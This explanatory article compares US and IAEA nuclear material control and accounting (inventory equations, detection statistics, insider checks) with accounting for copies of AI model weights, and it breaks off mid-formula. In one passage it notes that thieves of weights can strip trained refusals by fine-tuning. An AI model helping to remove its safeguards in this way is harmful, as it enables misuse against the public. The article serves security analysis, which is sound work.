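# Nuclear material accounting and the tracking of AI model weight copies

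## What are nuclear facilities and AI developers each trying to account for?

Nuclear material accounting is the practice of keeping measured records of the plutonium and enriched uranium at a facility and checking those records against what is physically there. Governments require it because a few kilograms of either can be enough for a nuclear weapon. AI developers have a similar concern about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with these files and suitable hardware can run the model. A plant manager asks how much plutonium there is, where it is, who can get at it and whether any is missing. A developer can ask the same questions about weights, although "missing" means something different for files, which can be stolen by copying them and leaving the originals in place.

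### Special nuclear material

Special nuclear material is the US legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. The numbers identify isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ in mass. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, according to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, so enrichment plants raise its share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it when their uranium fuel absorbs neutrons.

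Official figures differ on how much of this material is enough to matter. The US Department of Energy has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically sufficient for one explosive device. The IAEA plans its inspections around a larger amount, the "significant quantity", at which it can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and it allows for material lost in conversion and manufacturing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often misread this amount as the minimum for a bomb, and adds that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often. Because the IAEA is chronically short of money, the choice of figure is political as well as technical.

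US rules for licensed civilian facilities start their strictest regime at a lower amount still. The rules are Part 74 of the federal regulations, which the government keeps up to date online as eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985). They put different materials on one scale by means of the formula kilogram:

formula kilograms = [grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233)] ÷ 1,000

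Plutonium and uranium-233 count 2.5 times as much as uranium-235 because a weapon needs less of them. Five formula kilograms are called a "formula quantity", and the strictest accounting requirements apply to plants with at least that much. A plant reaches that level with 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, with 2 kilograms of plutonium (2.5 × 2 = 5), or with a mixture, such as 1 kilogram of plutonium and 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 (2.5 + 2.5 = 5).

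The formula counts only the uranium-235 in the uranium, and only if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more. So 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% and about 5.4 kilograms enriched to 93% each count as five formula kilograms. Ordinary reactor fuel counts as zero whatever its weight, though other parts of the same rules cover it.

| Material | Formula quantity (eCFR) | Hypothetically sufficient for one device (Department of Energy) | Significant quantity (IAEA) |
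|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg | 4 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg | 4 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 5 kg | no figure in the same statement | 25 kg |

Plutonium is so dense that 2 kilograms of the metal takes up roughly 100 cubic centimetres, about the volume of two eggs. Part 74 of the eCFR accordingly sorts weapons-usable material by how easily a person could carry it off. An item falls outside the most sensitive group if, for example, it is at least two metres long, or if it is encapsulated and weighs 50 kilograms or more. Material also falls outside the group if each container holds less than 0.05 formula kilograms, because a thief would have to empty more than a hundred containers, over a long period, to collect five formula kilograms.

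### Control and accounting

Nuclear accounting began as ordinary bookkeeping. In the early years of the nuclear age, the federal government owned all the special nuclear material in the United States, and its Atomic Energy Commission was financially responsible for tracking what it lent to scientists and organisations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the regulatory part of that work. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting* compares the old procedures to a bank account, except that staff can't count plutonium the way a teller counts banknotes. They have to weigh it and assay it (analyse how much of the weight is the material of interest), as a dealer does with gold.

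Nuclear facilities today account for their material mainly to verify that nobody has stolen it or diverted it to an unauthorised use. They do this in two ways, which give the activity its usual name, material control and accounting.

Material control deals with who can reach nuclear material and what they can do with it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What is Nuclear Material Control and Accounting?* lists access controls, key management, surveillance, and radiation monitors at exits as examples. These measures are meant to prevent a loss, or to detect it while it is happening or soon afterward.

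Nuclear material accounting tracks how much material a facility has and where it is. The operator divides the facility into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and keeps records. From time to time, the operator takes a physical inventory and subtracts it from the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. A positive remainder implies that material is missing.

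A badge reader on a vault door is a form of control, while weighing the cans in the vault and comparing the total with the ledger is accounting. Facilities need accounting because an employee with a legitimate reason to be in the vault may get past every guard and lock with a few grams at a time. The NRC says that accounting serves in particular to detect theft by one or more insiders after it has occurred. It does not physically stop anyone, but it can reveal a theft even if the guards noticed nothing.

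The NRC's rules apply to its licensees. The government's own nuclear sites, including those of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, follow a separate Department of Energy order, *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023).

AI developers can also distinguish control from accounting. Control is deciding which employees and programs may read the weights, while accounting would be knowing how many copies exist, where each one is and who is responsible for it. Most writing on weight security is about control.

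### Model weights and their size

Running a large AI model is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The input is text, images or sound in the form of numbers, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies it by. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when developers should release their weights to the public, describes them as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input and says they capture what the model has learned. Training adjusts the weights in an enormous number of small steps until the outputs are good. The result is a long list of numbers stored in a set of files.

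The size of those files follows from two figures:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. Models of that size are in use now. Mistral, a French developer, released the weights of one, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Developers can store the parameters less precisely, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. At one byte per parameter the same model takes up 1 terabyte, and at half a byte it takes up 500 gigabytes.

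How well their size protects 2 terabytes of weights from theft depends on how the thief copies them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, assumed in a study of how to protect weights that frontier models reach terabytes and will keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It contrasted the weights with a model's architecture, the design of the calculation, which is compact enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building. No one can memorise a trillion numbers, but 2 terabytes fits on a single portable drive, so size protects the weights much less against a person who can plug one in than against a hacker on a slow connection.

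### Why one copy is enough

For model weights, the amount that matters is one complete copy, because a thief who has one can duplicate it as many times as storage allows. With plutonium, 200 grams is only a tenth of a formula quantity, so someone who stole that much would need to steal more to reach the full amount.

That copy contains nearly everything the developer paid for. To build an equivalent model from scratch, a competitor would need the training data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND found that a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture,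 which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the machines that run them, also treats the marginal cost of reusing a stolen model as negligible.

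"Negligible" needs some qualification for the largest models. To run a 2-terabyte model at a useful speed, a thief would normally hold all of it in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. At 200 gigabytes of memory per chip, the weights alone would fill ten chips. Most individuals could not get that many, but a company, a government or anyone able to rent the machines easily could. Unlike weights, nuclear material must be converted before it can be used. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished weapon components takes on the order of 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months, assuming in both cases that the facilities already exist.

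A stolen copy is also more dangerous than an account with the developer's service, even a free and unlimited one. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It also trains the model to decline dangerous requests. A thief avoids the developer's controls and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that this takes a relatively small number of examples and leaves the model's capabilities intact. Fine-tuning removes the restrictions permanently, while tricking a model with a clever prompt has only a temporary effect.

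The strategic value of a stolen copy is easier to overstate than the danger of its misuse. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Yet *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models, which anyone can download, as catching up with closed systems in only a few months. If that is right, a thief who steals a leading model and cannot improve on it gains only a few months' advantage, whereas plutonium-239 keeps its value for millennia. The danger of misuse does not fade in the same way, because a model that could help with an attack this year can still do so after better models appear.

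All this applies to weights the developer means to keep private. Once a developer has published a model, as Mistral did, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, and there is no reason to count them either.

### Missing material and extra copies

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that matter cannot be in two places at once. Any material a thief takes is missing from the vault, and a careful enough measurement will find the loss. For example, if a vault holds ten cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each and someone removes two, the ledger will show ten kilograms but the scales will show eight.

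Suppose a developer has forty copies of a model on its systems, each listed in a register, and someone copies one of them to a drive and leaves. An auditor who checks the register the next morning will find all forty copies intact and will not know about the forty-first, which is on the drive. Nuclear accounting is used to detect missing material, but a developer worries about an extra copy somewhere else, which it cannot detect by counting its own copies, however exactly.

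Part 74 of the eCFR requires a uranium enrichment plant to be able to detect unauthorised production of enriched uranium as well as missing uranium. That production needs enrichment equipment and a supply of uranium, and the plant's operator knows where both are, whereas copying a model weight file needs only read access and somewhere to store the copy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, which counted leaks as well as thefts, had already found at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. Those leaks became known because the weights appeared online. A thief who kept the files private would leave no such trace, and the developer would still have its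 own copy. The absence of confirmed thefts is therefore weaker evidence that nothing has been stolen than a clean inventory at a plutonium plant would be.

Files are easier to account for than plutonium in that they can be counted exactly, and a computer can check whether two of them are identical. But developers constantly make new copies during normal work, which makes accounting harder. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed protections against the most capable attackers, lists training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings among the operations that need direct access to the weights. Copies arise particularly during training, checkpointing, evaluation and serving. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to account for the copies they store. To do that, a developer has to distinguish the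 copies it meant to make from any it did not, and it can inspect only the machines it knows about.

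## How does a nuclear facility keep its books and take a physical inventory?

Two US fuel plants, one in Virginia and one in Tennessee, are currently licensed to hold and use five or more formula kilograms, and both make fuel for the US Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium. Part 74 of the eCFR exempts nuclear reactors, reprocessing plants, waste disposal and spent fuel storage from the strict accounting rules that apply at that level. Each plant subject to these rules must write a fundamental nuclear material control plan that describes how it will comply, and the NRC must approve the plan.

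### Receiving and measuring material

Suppose a drum of uranium oxide arrives at the plant. The shipper's papers give the amount of uranium-235 in it, but the plant has to measure the amount for itself. Staff weigh the oxide, take a sample, and analyse the sample for its uranium content and its enrichment. If the drum holds 12 kilograms of oxide, 84.6% of the oxide is uranium and 93% of the uranium is uranium-235, then the drum contains

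12 × 0.846 × 0.93 = 9.44 kilograms of uranium-235.

All three numbers come from measurements, and each has its own error. Part 74 therefore requires plants to calibrate their instruments against national standards, to test whether a sample represents the container it came from, and to estimate the uncertainty of every quantity in the books.

The plant then compares its result with the shipper's. It has to investigate if the difference is more than twice its estimated standard deviation and also more than 50 grams or 0.5% of the amount, whichever is larger. For this drum, 0.5% is 47 grams, so the 50-gram threshold applies. A difference of 30 grams would need no investigation, however precise the instruments are.

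The shipment also goes into a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. Any NRC licensee that ships or receives a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 must file a report there. The shipper files by the end of the next working day, and the receiver files within ten days of the drum's arrival. Because both companies report the same drum, neither can change its own record without creating a mismatch. An import has no US shipper, so the receiving plant completes both the shipper's and the receiver's parts of the report and independently tests the material's identity, weight and enrichment.

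Twice a year the plant also files a material balance report, with a list of its physical inventory. The database uses the transactions reported to it to calculate what the plant's balance should be. If the NRC notifies the plant of a discrepancy between the reported and calculated balances, the plant has 30 days to resolve it.

### Items, seals and signatures

Once the drum is inside, the custodian of its accounting area is responsible for it. Part 74 requires the operator to draw the boundaries of each area so that its custodian can carry out that responsibility in practice. A custodian whose area included both a vault and a chemical process on the far side of the site could hardly vouch for either. Dividing the plant into areas also makes a shortage in the plant's total easier to trace, because it will show up in a particular area's books.

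The plant needs a signed document for each transfer of material between custodians, stating all the quantities. It also has to keep track of the forms, including blank ones, since a thief could fill one in to explain why a can is missing from its shelf.

Much of the material on site consists of items. Part 74 defines an item as a discrete quantity or container that has its own identity and an assigned content and is not undergoing processing. The drum of oxide is an item while it sits in the vault. Once an operator empties it into a tank of acid, it is no longer an item, and the plant can follow the uranium only by measuring it. At the end of the process, staff create new items by putting the product into containers, measuring it and giving each container a number.

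Plants seal containers after measuring them because remeasuring every can at every inventory would take a very long time. The legal term is tamper-safing, which means using devices on containers or vaults so that any interference with the contents leaves a clear sign. If a seal is intact, the plant can keep relying on the old measurement. This works only if nobody could have reached the material between the measurement and the sealing, so the definition covers both when and how staff apply the device.

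A thief with a spare seal could also open a can, take some of the contents and reseal the can. The rules for the next tier of plants down, which hold material of moderate strategic significance, explicitly require those that use seals to control access to unused seals and to record the date and time staff apply each one.

### The physical inventory

A plant with a formula quantity must take a physical inventory at least every six calendar months. A new plant starts with one every two months, and can move to the six-month interval only after it has completed at least three and the NRC has formally approved its performance. A plant with relevant experience may ask to switch earlier.

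The main difficulty is that material moves, so before the count the operator sets a cut-off for transfers and processing. This lets staff count every quantity exactly once. The records also need a cut-off, so that the books include all of the period's transfers and no others. Each person has written instructions on what to prepare beforehand and what to do on the day. In the moderate tier, those instructions must also specify how far the operator will shut down and clean out each process, or keep it static.

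Then staff go through the plant. For sealed containers they confirm the identity and the recorded content. For material still in the process they measure whatever nobody has measured before, and they remeasure anything that has sat without a seal or similar protection since its last measurement. The total is the ending inventory. The plant compares it with the books by means of one equation:

ID = BI + A − R − EI

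ID is the inventory difference, BI is the beginning inventory, A is the additions during the period, R is the removals, and EI is the ending inventory. The book inventory is BI + A − R.

The ledger below shows kilograms of uranium-235 at an imaginary plant with two areas. The vault holds sealed containers, and the process area turns oxide into fuel.

| | Vault | Process area | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
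| Beginning inventory (BI) | 80.00 | 40.00 | 120.00 |
| Received from outside | +45.00 | 0 | +45.00 |
| Received from the other area | +40.00 | +42.00 | cancels out |
| Sent to the other area | −42.00 | −40.00 | cancels out |
| Shipped to customers | −38.00 | 0 | −38.00 |
| Measured waste sent off site | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Book inventory | 85.00 | 41.40 | 126.40 |
| Ending inventory (EI) | 85.00 | 41.32 | 126.32 |
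| Inventory difference (ID) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For the whole plant, ID = 120.00 + 45.00 − 38.60 − 126.32 = 0.08 kilograms. The books list 80 grams more than the staff found, and the entire difference is in the process area.

The NRC says in its guide to the rules, *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, that a facility holding only items should have a difference of exactly zero between its books and its physical inventory. Any other result is a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the records are wrong. In a plant that processes material, the NRC expects the difference to be somewhat above or below zero because of measurement uncertainty, recording errors and material that sticks inside the equipment. Whether 80 grams is too much depends on the standard error of the inventory difference, which is the spread that measurement error alone would produce.

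Mistakes in the cut-off can easily be much larger than a figure like that. If a worker moves a 2-kilogram can from the vault to the process area after one team has counted it and before the other team arrives, both teams include it. The ending inventory comes out at 128.32 kilograms and the difference becomes −1.92, an apparent gain. If somebody had stolen 2 kilograms, the double count would have hidden the theft. A late entry in the records can instead create an apparent loss. If a 3-kilogram shipment left before the count but the clerk posts it to the following period, the difference rises to 3.08 kilograms and the plant starts looking for uranium it has already shipped to a customer.

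Scrap is hard to measure because cuttings, residues and contaminated rags are uneven, so a sample from one part of a container may differ a lot from the rest. Part 74 requires plants to keep scrap separate until they have established how much nuclear material it contains. If the standard deviation of the measurement exceeds 5% of the amount, the plant normally has to recover the material from the scrap within six months of the end of the inventory period, after which it can measure the material better.

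After the count, the plant adjusts its books to match the physical result. The imaginary plant will start its next period with 126.32 kilograms, and the 80 grams will no longer appear in the running balance, only in the record of past inventory differences. An operator looking for a slow loss therefore has to examine a series of past differences as well as the latest one. The NRC regards physical inventories as the most reliable way to detect slow losses. They also show whether the quicker checks between inventories are working.

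### Checking items by sampling

A missing can of highly enriched uranium could otherwise go unnoticed for six months, so plants also check their items between inventories. They can check a sample instead of every item, but Part 74 requires a statistical sampling plan with at least a 99% chance of detecting item losses that add up to five formula kilograms anywhere in the plant. The plant chooses the sample size.

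That size follows from a short calculation. Take a plant with N items, of which r are missing, and suppose staff check n of them at random. A particular missing item escapes the check with probability 1 − n/N. All r escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r, and the plant needs this to be no more than 0.01. Solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − 0.01^(1/r)).

If the plant has 1,000 items with 0.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in each, a thief would have to take ten of them to reach five formula kilograms. With r = 10, the formula gives n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.631), or about 370 items. (It is slightly cautious, because it ignores the fact that staff never draw the same item twice. An exact calculation gives 368.)

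The result depends heavily on how much is in each item:

| Formula kilograms per item | Missing items that make up five formula kilograms | Items to check out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | about 45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | about 370 |
| 1.25 | 4 | about 684 |
| 5 | 1 | 990 |

The third row would apply if the same cans held 0.5 kilograms of plutonium each, because plutonium counts 2.5 times as much. In the last row, a single item is enough, and sampling saves almost no work.

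A smaller theft has a fair chance of going undetected in one round. Checking 370 of 1,000 items gives a 37% chance of discovering a single missing can and a 75% chance of discovering at least one of three. But the plant draws a new sample each round, so a later check can find a loss that an earlier one missed. If the rounds are independent, the chance that one missing can goes undetected through six of them is 0.63^6, or about 6%. These figures assume that staff choose at random and that nobody can predict the choice, because an insider who knew which 370 cans were next could take ten of the others without that round detecting it.

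How often the plant has to achieve the 99% depends on where the items are and how easily a person could carry them off. For the most portable weapons-usable material, the interval is 30 days in a vault and three working days elsewhere in the protected area around it. For less portable material, it is generally 60 days in a vault and seven days elsewhere. This gives plants a reason to use vaults, because they have to check items kept elsewhere roughly ten times as often.

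Staff check that each item in the sample is present and intact. They do not normally measure it again, so the method relies on the original measurement and on how well the item has been protected since. Part 74 therefore allows this method only for items whose measurement has been independently confirmed and which are then kept under seal, in a vault or similarly secure area, or encased so that any removal would leave an obvious and permanent mark. There is an exception for small laboratory samples. Uranium in the middle of a chemical process meets none of these conditions, so the plant has to monitor it by comparing what goes into each stage with what comes out.

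### Independent staff and falsified records

Employees enter the figures for beginning inventory, additions and removals, so a thief who works at the plant may be able to change them. The missing can will then not appear in the book inventory. In the ledger above, someone who took a 2-kilogram can from the vault and recorded a false shipment of the same size would bring the difference back to zero.

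Part 74 requires the accounting staff to be independent of production. A production manager who has to deliver fuel on schedule has a reason to postpone a shutdown for inventory, or to blame a faulty scale for a difference between the books and the inventory. A process operator who handled the uranium and kept the accounts could steal some and record it as waste. The plant must separate these functions so that the work of one person or unit serves as a check on the work of others. It must also have the whole accounting system independently assessed at least once a year, and its managers must document what they did about the previous assessment's recommendations.

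Besides this general separation, the rule requires the plant to have enough checks and balances to detect false data that could conceal a theft. The plant must be able to detect falsification by any single individual, "including an employee in any position", which covers the plant manager and the head of accounting. It must also be able to detect collusion between a person with accounting duties and another who has responsibility or control in both the accounting system and the physical protection system (the guards, barriers and alarms). This pair is particularly dangerous because an accounting clerk could falsify an entry and a supervisor with authority over both systems could let the can through the gate.

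One person can write the false shipment into the vault's ledger. But the database would lack a matching report from the customer, who never received anything, and nobody would have made the measurement that the plant's shipping procedures require. If the thief instead invented a transfer to the process area, the custodian there would have to sign for it and would then be 2 kilograms short at the next inventory.

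A conspiracy of three people could get around more of these checks, and Part 74 does not require a plant to detect one. Its rule for formula quantities also leaves out some pairs of employees, such as two process operators with no accounting duties. The broader rule for the moderate tier, which the NRC issued 15 years later, in 2002, covers any two individuals if at least one of them has authorised access to the material.

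NRC inspectors provide an outside check. At a plant with a formula quantity of unirradiated material, the operator may not tell its employees that a safeguards inspector has arrived or is about to arrive, unless the inspector asks it to. Inspectors assigned to a site get the same immediate access as regular employees. On request, fuel plants must also give them a rent-free office where they can work without being seen or overheard.

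### Lighter rules for less sensitive material

The duties become lighter as the material becomes less useful for making a bomb. US rules call this usefulness "strategic significance". Material of moderate strategic significance includes more than 1 kilogram but less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also includes 10 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. The uranium in ordinary reactor fuel has low strategic significance.

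| | Formula quantity | Moderate significance | Low significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory at least every | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Independent assessment at least every | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Loss of items the plant must detect | Five formula kilograms in total, with 99% power and within set times | 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of uranium-235 | "Substantial quantities" |
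| Falsification the plant must detect | By one person or by certain pairs | By one person, or by two if either has authorised access to the material | No specific requirement |

The moderate tier has a smaller threshold for items than the formula-quantity tier, but it sets no deadline for discovering a loss, while a plant with a formula quantity may have only three working days. Plants in both lower tiers also don't have to track items that exist for less than about two weeks, or a limited stock of small items.

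The low tier's full duties apply only above one "effective kilogram". For low-enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the uranium's weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. At 5% enrichment, 1 kilogram counts as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 effective kilograms, so a plant needs more than 400 kilograms to exceed that threshold. Enrichment plants follow their own schedule because they cannot easily stop. They take an inventory of the uranium inside the running equipment at least every 65 days and calculate a material balance for the whole plant at least every 370 days.

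Licensees outside all these programmes, including nuclear power stations, must still take an inventory every 12 months if they are authorised to hold more than 350 grams. They keep the results on file but do not have to report them. Licensees must report any shipment or receipt of one gram or more.

### Government sites and international safeguards

The Department of Energy's order for the government's own nuclear sites guards against much the same danger as Part 74. The main difference is who supervises the sites. The NRC regulates private companies from outside, while the Department is responsible for its own sites, writes their rules and oversees the contractors that run most of them.

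The IAEA, by contrast, uses international safeguards to detect whether a state is diverting material from peaceful use to weapons. In that case, the plant's managers, accountants and guards might all be following the government's orders, so separating accounting from production would offer little protection. IAEA inspectors therefore take their own measurements, apply their own seals and cameras, and compare the results with the state's declarations. The state remains responsible for protecting the plant against thieves. Both systems use the same arithmetic, although the IAEA calls the inventory difference "material unaccounted for". Some US civilian plants come under both systems, and Part 74 then requires them to resolve differences with their shippers for individual batches as well as whole shipments.

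### Part 74 and the 2026 rule changes

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations. The deadline was 18 months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026), and it passed in November 2026. The rewrite has been extensive, but the rulemakings closest to nuclear accounting have not changed the duties described here.

Part 74 did change slightly on 30 March 2026. The NRC had created a new licensing route for advanced reactors, called Part 53, and it gave those reactors the exemptions that reactors licensed under the older rules already had. That change did not stem from the executive order. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes Part 53 as a response to an earlier statute, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. One other passage of Part 74 will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends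 it, but it concerns only whose interpretations of the rules bind the agency.

The security proposal, published in June 2026, would revise Parts 26, 72, 73 and 95, loosening requirements for guarding plants, drug testing and handling classified information. NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, a proposal that covers fuel plants and reprocessing, lists seven parts to amend, but not Part 74. In October the agency completed a rule that amends only Parts 50 and 53, which deal with reactor licensing. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, gHale (2026) called it the first major change to NRC's reactor regulations under the order.

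The materials proposal could still affect which plants must follow Part 74. The Department of Energy has set up a pilot programme for new fuel production lines that supply test reactors. According to the NRC proposal, these lines need no NRC licence as long as their purposes are non-commercial. Part 74 binds only licensees, so a pilot line would come under it only if its operator later applied for a commercial licence.

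## How does a facility tell a loss from a measurement error?

The imaginary fuel plant finished its inventory 80 grams short. It calculated that difference from four measured totals, each with some error. Whether the 80 grams needs an explanation depends on how large those errors are.

### Why the difference is almost never zero

Each measurement has several small errors. The scale reads a little high or low, the sample is slightly richer or poorer than the rest of the drum, and the laboratory analysis has its own error. Random errors partly cancel out across batches, but a bias, which is an error that always goes in the same direction, does not.

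Suppose a plant feeds 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 into its process in 400 batches of 5 kilograms. If each batch has a random error of 0.5%, or 25 grams, the error in the total is typically √400 × 25 = 500 grams. If the scale also reads 0.1% too high, it adds only 5 grams per batch, but over 400 batches that comes to 2 kilograms. The books then include 2 kilograms of uranium that never existed, and at the next inventory it appears to be missing. (If the plant weighs its product on the same scale, most of the bias cancels.)

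Plants check their instruments for bias by testing them against standards. Under Part 74 of the eCFR, they correct individual items for the larger biases and apply the rest as a single correction to the inventory difference. If a test result is so far off that it would occur by chance only one time in a thousand, the plant must stop using that measurement system for accounting until it fixes the problem.

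Some uranium, called holdup, also stays behind in pipes, filters and ventilation ducts. Staff clean out what they can and estimate the rest, often by measuring radiation from outside the equipment. If they underestimate the holdup, the plant shows an apparent loss, then an apparent gain when someone later cleans out that uranium.

Waste causes similar trouble. Staff usually measure the radiation that comes through a drum's wall instead of sampling the contents. If their figure is too low, the books still list uranium that has already gone for disposal.

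### The standard error and the threshold for investigation

The standard error of the inventory difference combines all the measurement errors in the four totals. If those errors are independent, then

standard error = √(σ(BI)² + σ(A)² + σ(R)² + σ(EI)²)

where each σ is the standard deviation of one total: beginning inventory, additions, removals and ending inventory. If these are 40, 50, 50 and 60 grams at the imaginary plant, the standard error is 101 grams. The 80-gram difference is smaller than that. With nothing missing, about 43% of inventories would show a difference at least this large in one direction or the other. The plant has no reason to suspect a theft, although a theft of 80 grams would look just the same.

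Part 74 requires the standard error to stay below 0.1% of the active inventory, which is roughly the amount of material whose measurement errors can affect the result. To calculate the active inventory, the plant adds the four totals and leaves out any value that appears twice from the same measurement. For example, a sealed can that sat in the vault for the whole period is in both the beginning and the ending inventory, so any error in its recorded content cancels. The imaginary plant's totals add up to about 330 kilograms. If 30 kilograms stayed sealed throughout, the plant subtracts it from both inventories, which leaves an active inventory of about 270 kilograms. The plant's standard error of 101 grams is well below the resulting limit of 270 grams.

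According to the NRC's 1995 guidance for plants with a formula quantity, the 1970s limit was equivalent to about 0.125% of active inventory, and the agency tightened it because instruments had improved. Plants in the moderate tier still have a limit of 0.125%.

A plant must investigate and report an inventory difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount, which is 300 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 200 grams of plutonium or uranium-233. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss of more than three standard errors about once in 740 inventories, or once in 370 years at two inventories a year. The fixed amount matters only at plants with very small standard errors, which would otherwise have to investigate trivial differences.

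### How large a loss can go unnoticed

Three standard errors is more material at a bigger plant. A plant with an active inventory of 2,000 kilograms and a standard error just under the limit, or about 2 kilograms, has to investigate a difference above 6 kilograms. If somebody steals 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a full formula quantity, the measured difference will be 5 kilograms plus or minus the measurement error. It will exceed 6 kilograms only if the error adds more than 1 kilogram, or half a standard error, which would happen about 31% of the time. The plant would have no duty to investigate the other 69% of the time.

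The general formula for a loss L and a standard error σ is

chance of exceeding the threshold = Φ(L/σ − 3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. For a loss of 5 kilograms at plants just within the limit, it falls quickly as the active inventory grows:

| Active inventory | Standard error | Threshold | Chance that a 5 kg loss exceeds it |
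|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg | almost 100% |
| 1,000 kg | 1 kg | 3 kg | 98% |
| 2,000 kg | 2 kg | 6 kg | 31% |
| 3,000 kg | 3 kg | 9 kg | 9% |
| 5,000 kg | 5 kg | 15 kg | 2% |

Plutonium plants have this problem at smaller inventories because a formula quantity of plutonium is only 2 kilograms. A plutonium plant with an active inventory of 800 kilograms has the same 31% chance as the uranium plant with 2,000 kilograms.

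The 2,000-kilogram plant could lower its threshold from 6 kilograms to 3.3, or 1.65 standard errors. It would then catch the 5-kilogram theft about 80% of the time, but 5% of inventories with nothing missing would also trigger an investigation. The IAEA usually aims for a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This requires a threshold 1.65 standard errors above zero and a loss another 1.65 above the threshold, so the standard error can be at most the loss divided by 3.3. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity, the standard error can be at most 2.4 kilograms.

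In *Safeguards Inventory and Process Monitoring Regulatory Comparison*, Cavaluzzi and Gibbs (2013) calculated the size at which model plants stop meeting this aim. One model plant took inventory twice a year and made mixed oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, with 4% plutonium. Its standard error passed 2.4 kilograms once it processed more than 33.7 tonnes of fuel material a year. Four of the eleven real plants they listed had a larger capacity. Above 60.6 tonnes, even a plant that met the NRC's 0.1% limit could have too large an error.

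Cavaluzzi and Gibbs concluded that regulators should set detection thresholds as fixed amounts of material. A fixed amount suits the purpose better than a percentage because the amount needed for a bomb does not depend on the plant's size. But a fixed limit can be impossible to meet. The Department of Energy's existing fixed limit worked out at a standard error of 1 kilogram of plutonium for the model plant. Even with an inventory every two months, the plant could not meet that limit if it handled more than 41.6 tonnes a year. Better instruments would not help much, because measurement was already close to the state of the art.

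Inventories are also slow. A plant with a formula quantity has 45 days from the start of the count to calculate the difference and its standard error. If a thief took uranium the day after one inventory, more than seven months could pass before the plant had the result of the next.

### Monitoring each production step

In 1987, the NRC adopted a requirement that plants test each production step for losses every few days. Part 74 calls each step a unit process and requires the plant to base the step's inputs and outputs on measurements. The test must have at least a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss (one that happens between one test and the next) of five formula kilograms. The plant must be able to detect the loss within three working days for the most portable weapons-usable material and within seven calendar days for the rest. These deadlines apply to accessible locations, where someone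 could take material without visibly breaking into the equipment.

A single step handles far less material in three days than a whole plant does in six months, so the measurement errors are smaller. If 40 kilograms pass through with a total error of 0.5%, the standard deviation is 200 grams, and a loss of 5 kilograms is 25 times the standard deviation.

The NRC gives a formula for the alarm threshold. For a quantity that goes up when material is missing, it is

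A = G + m − 1.65σ

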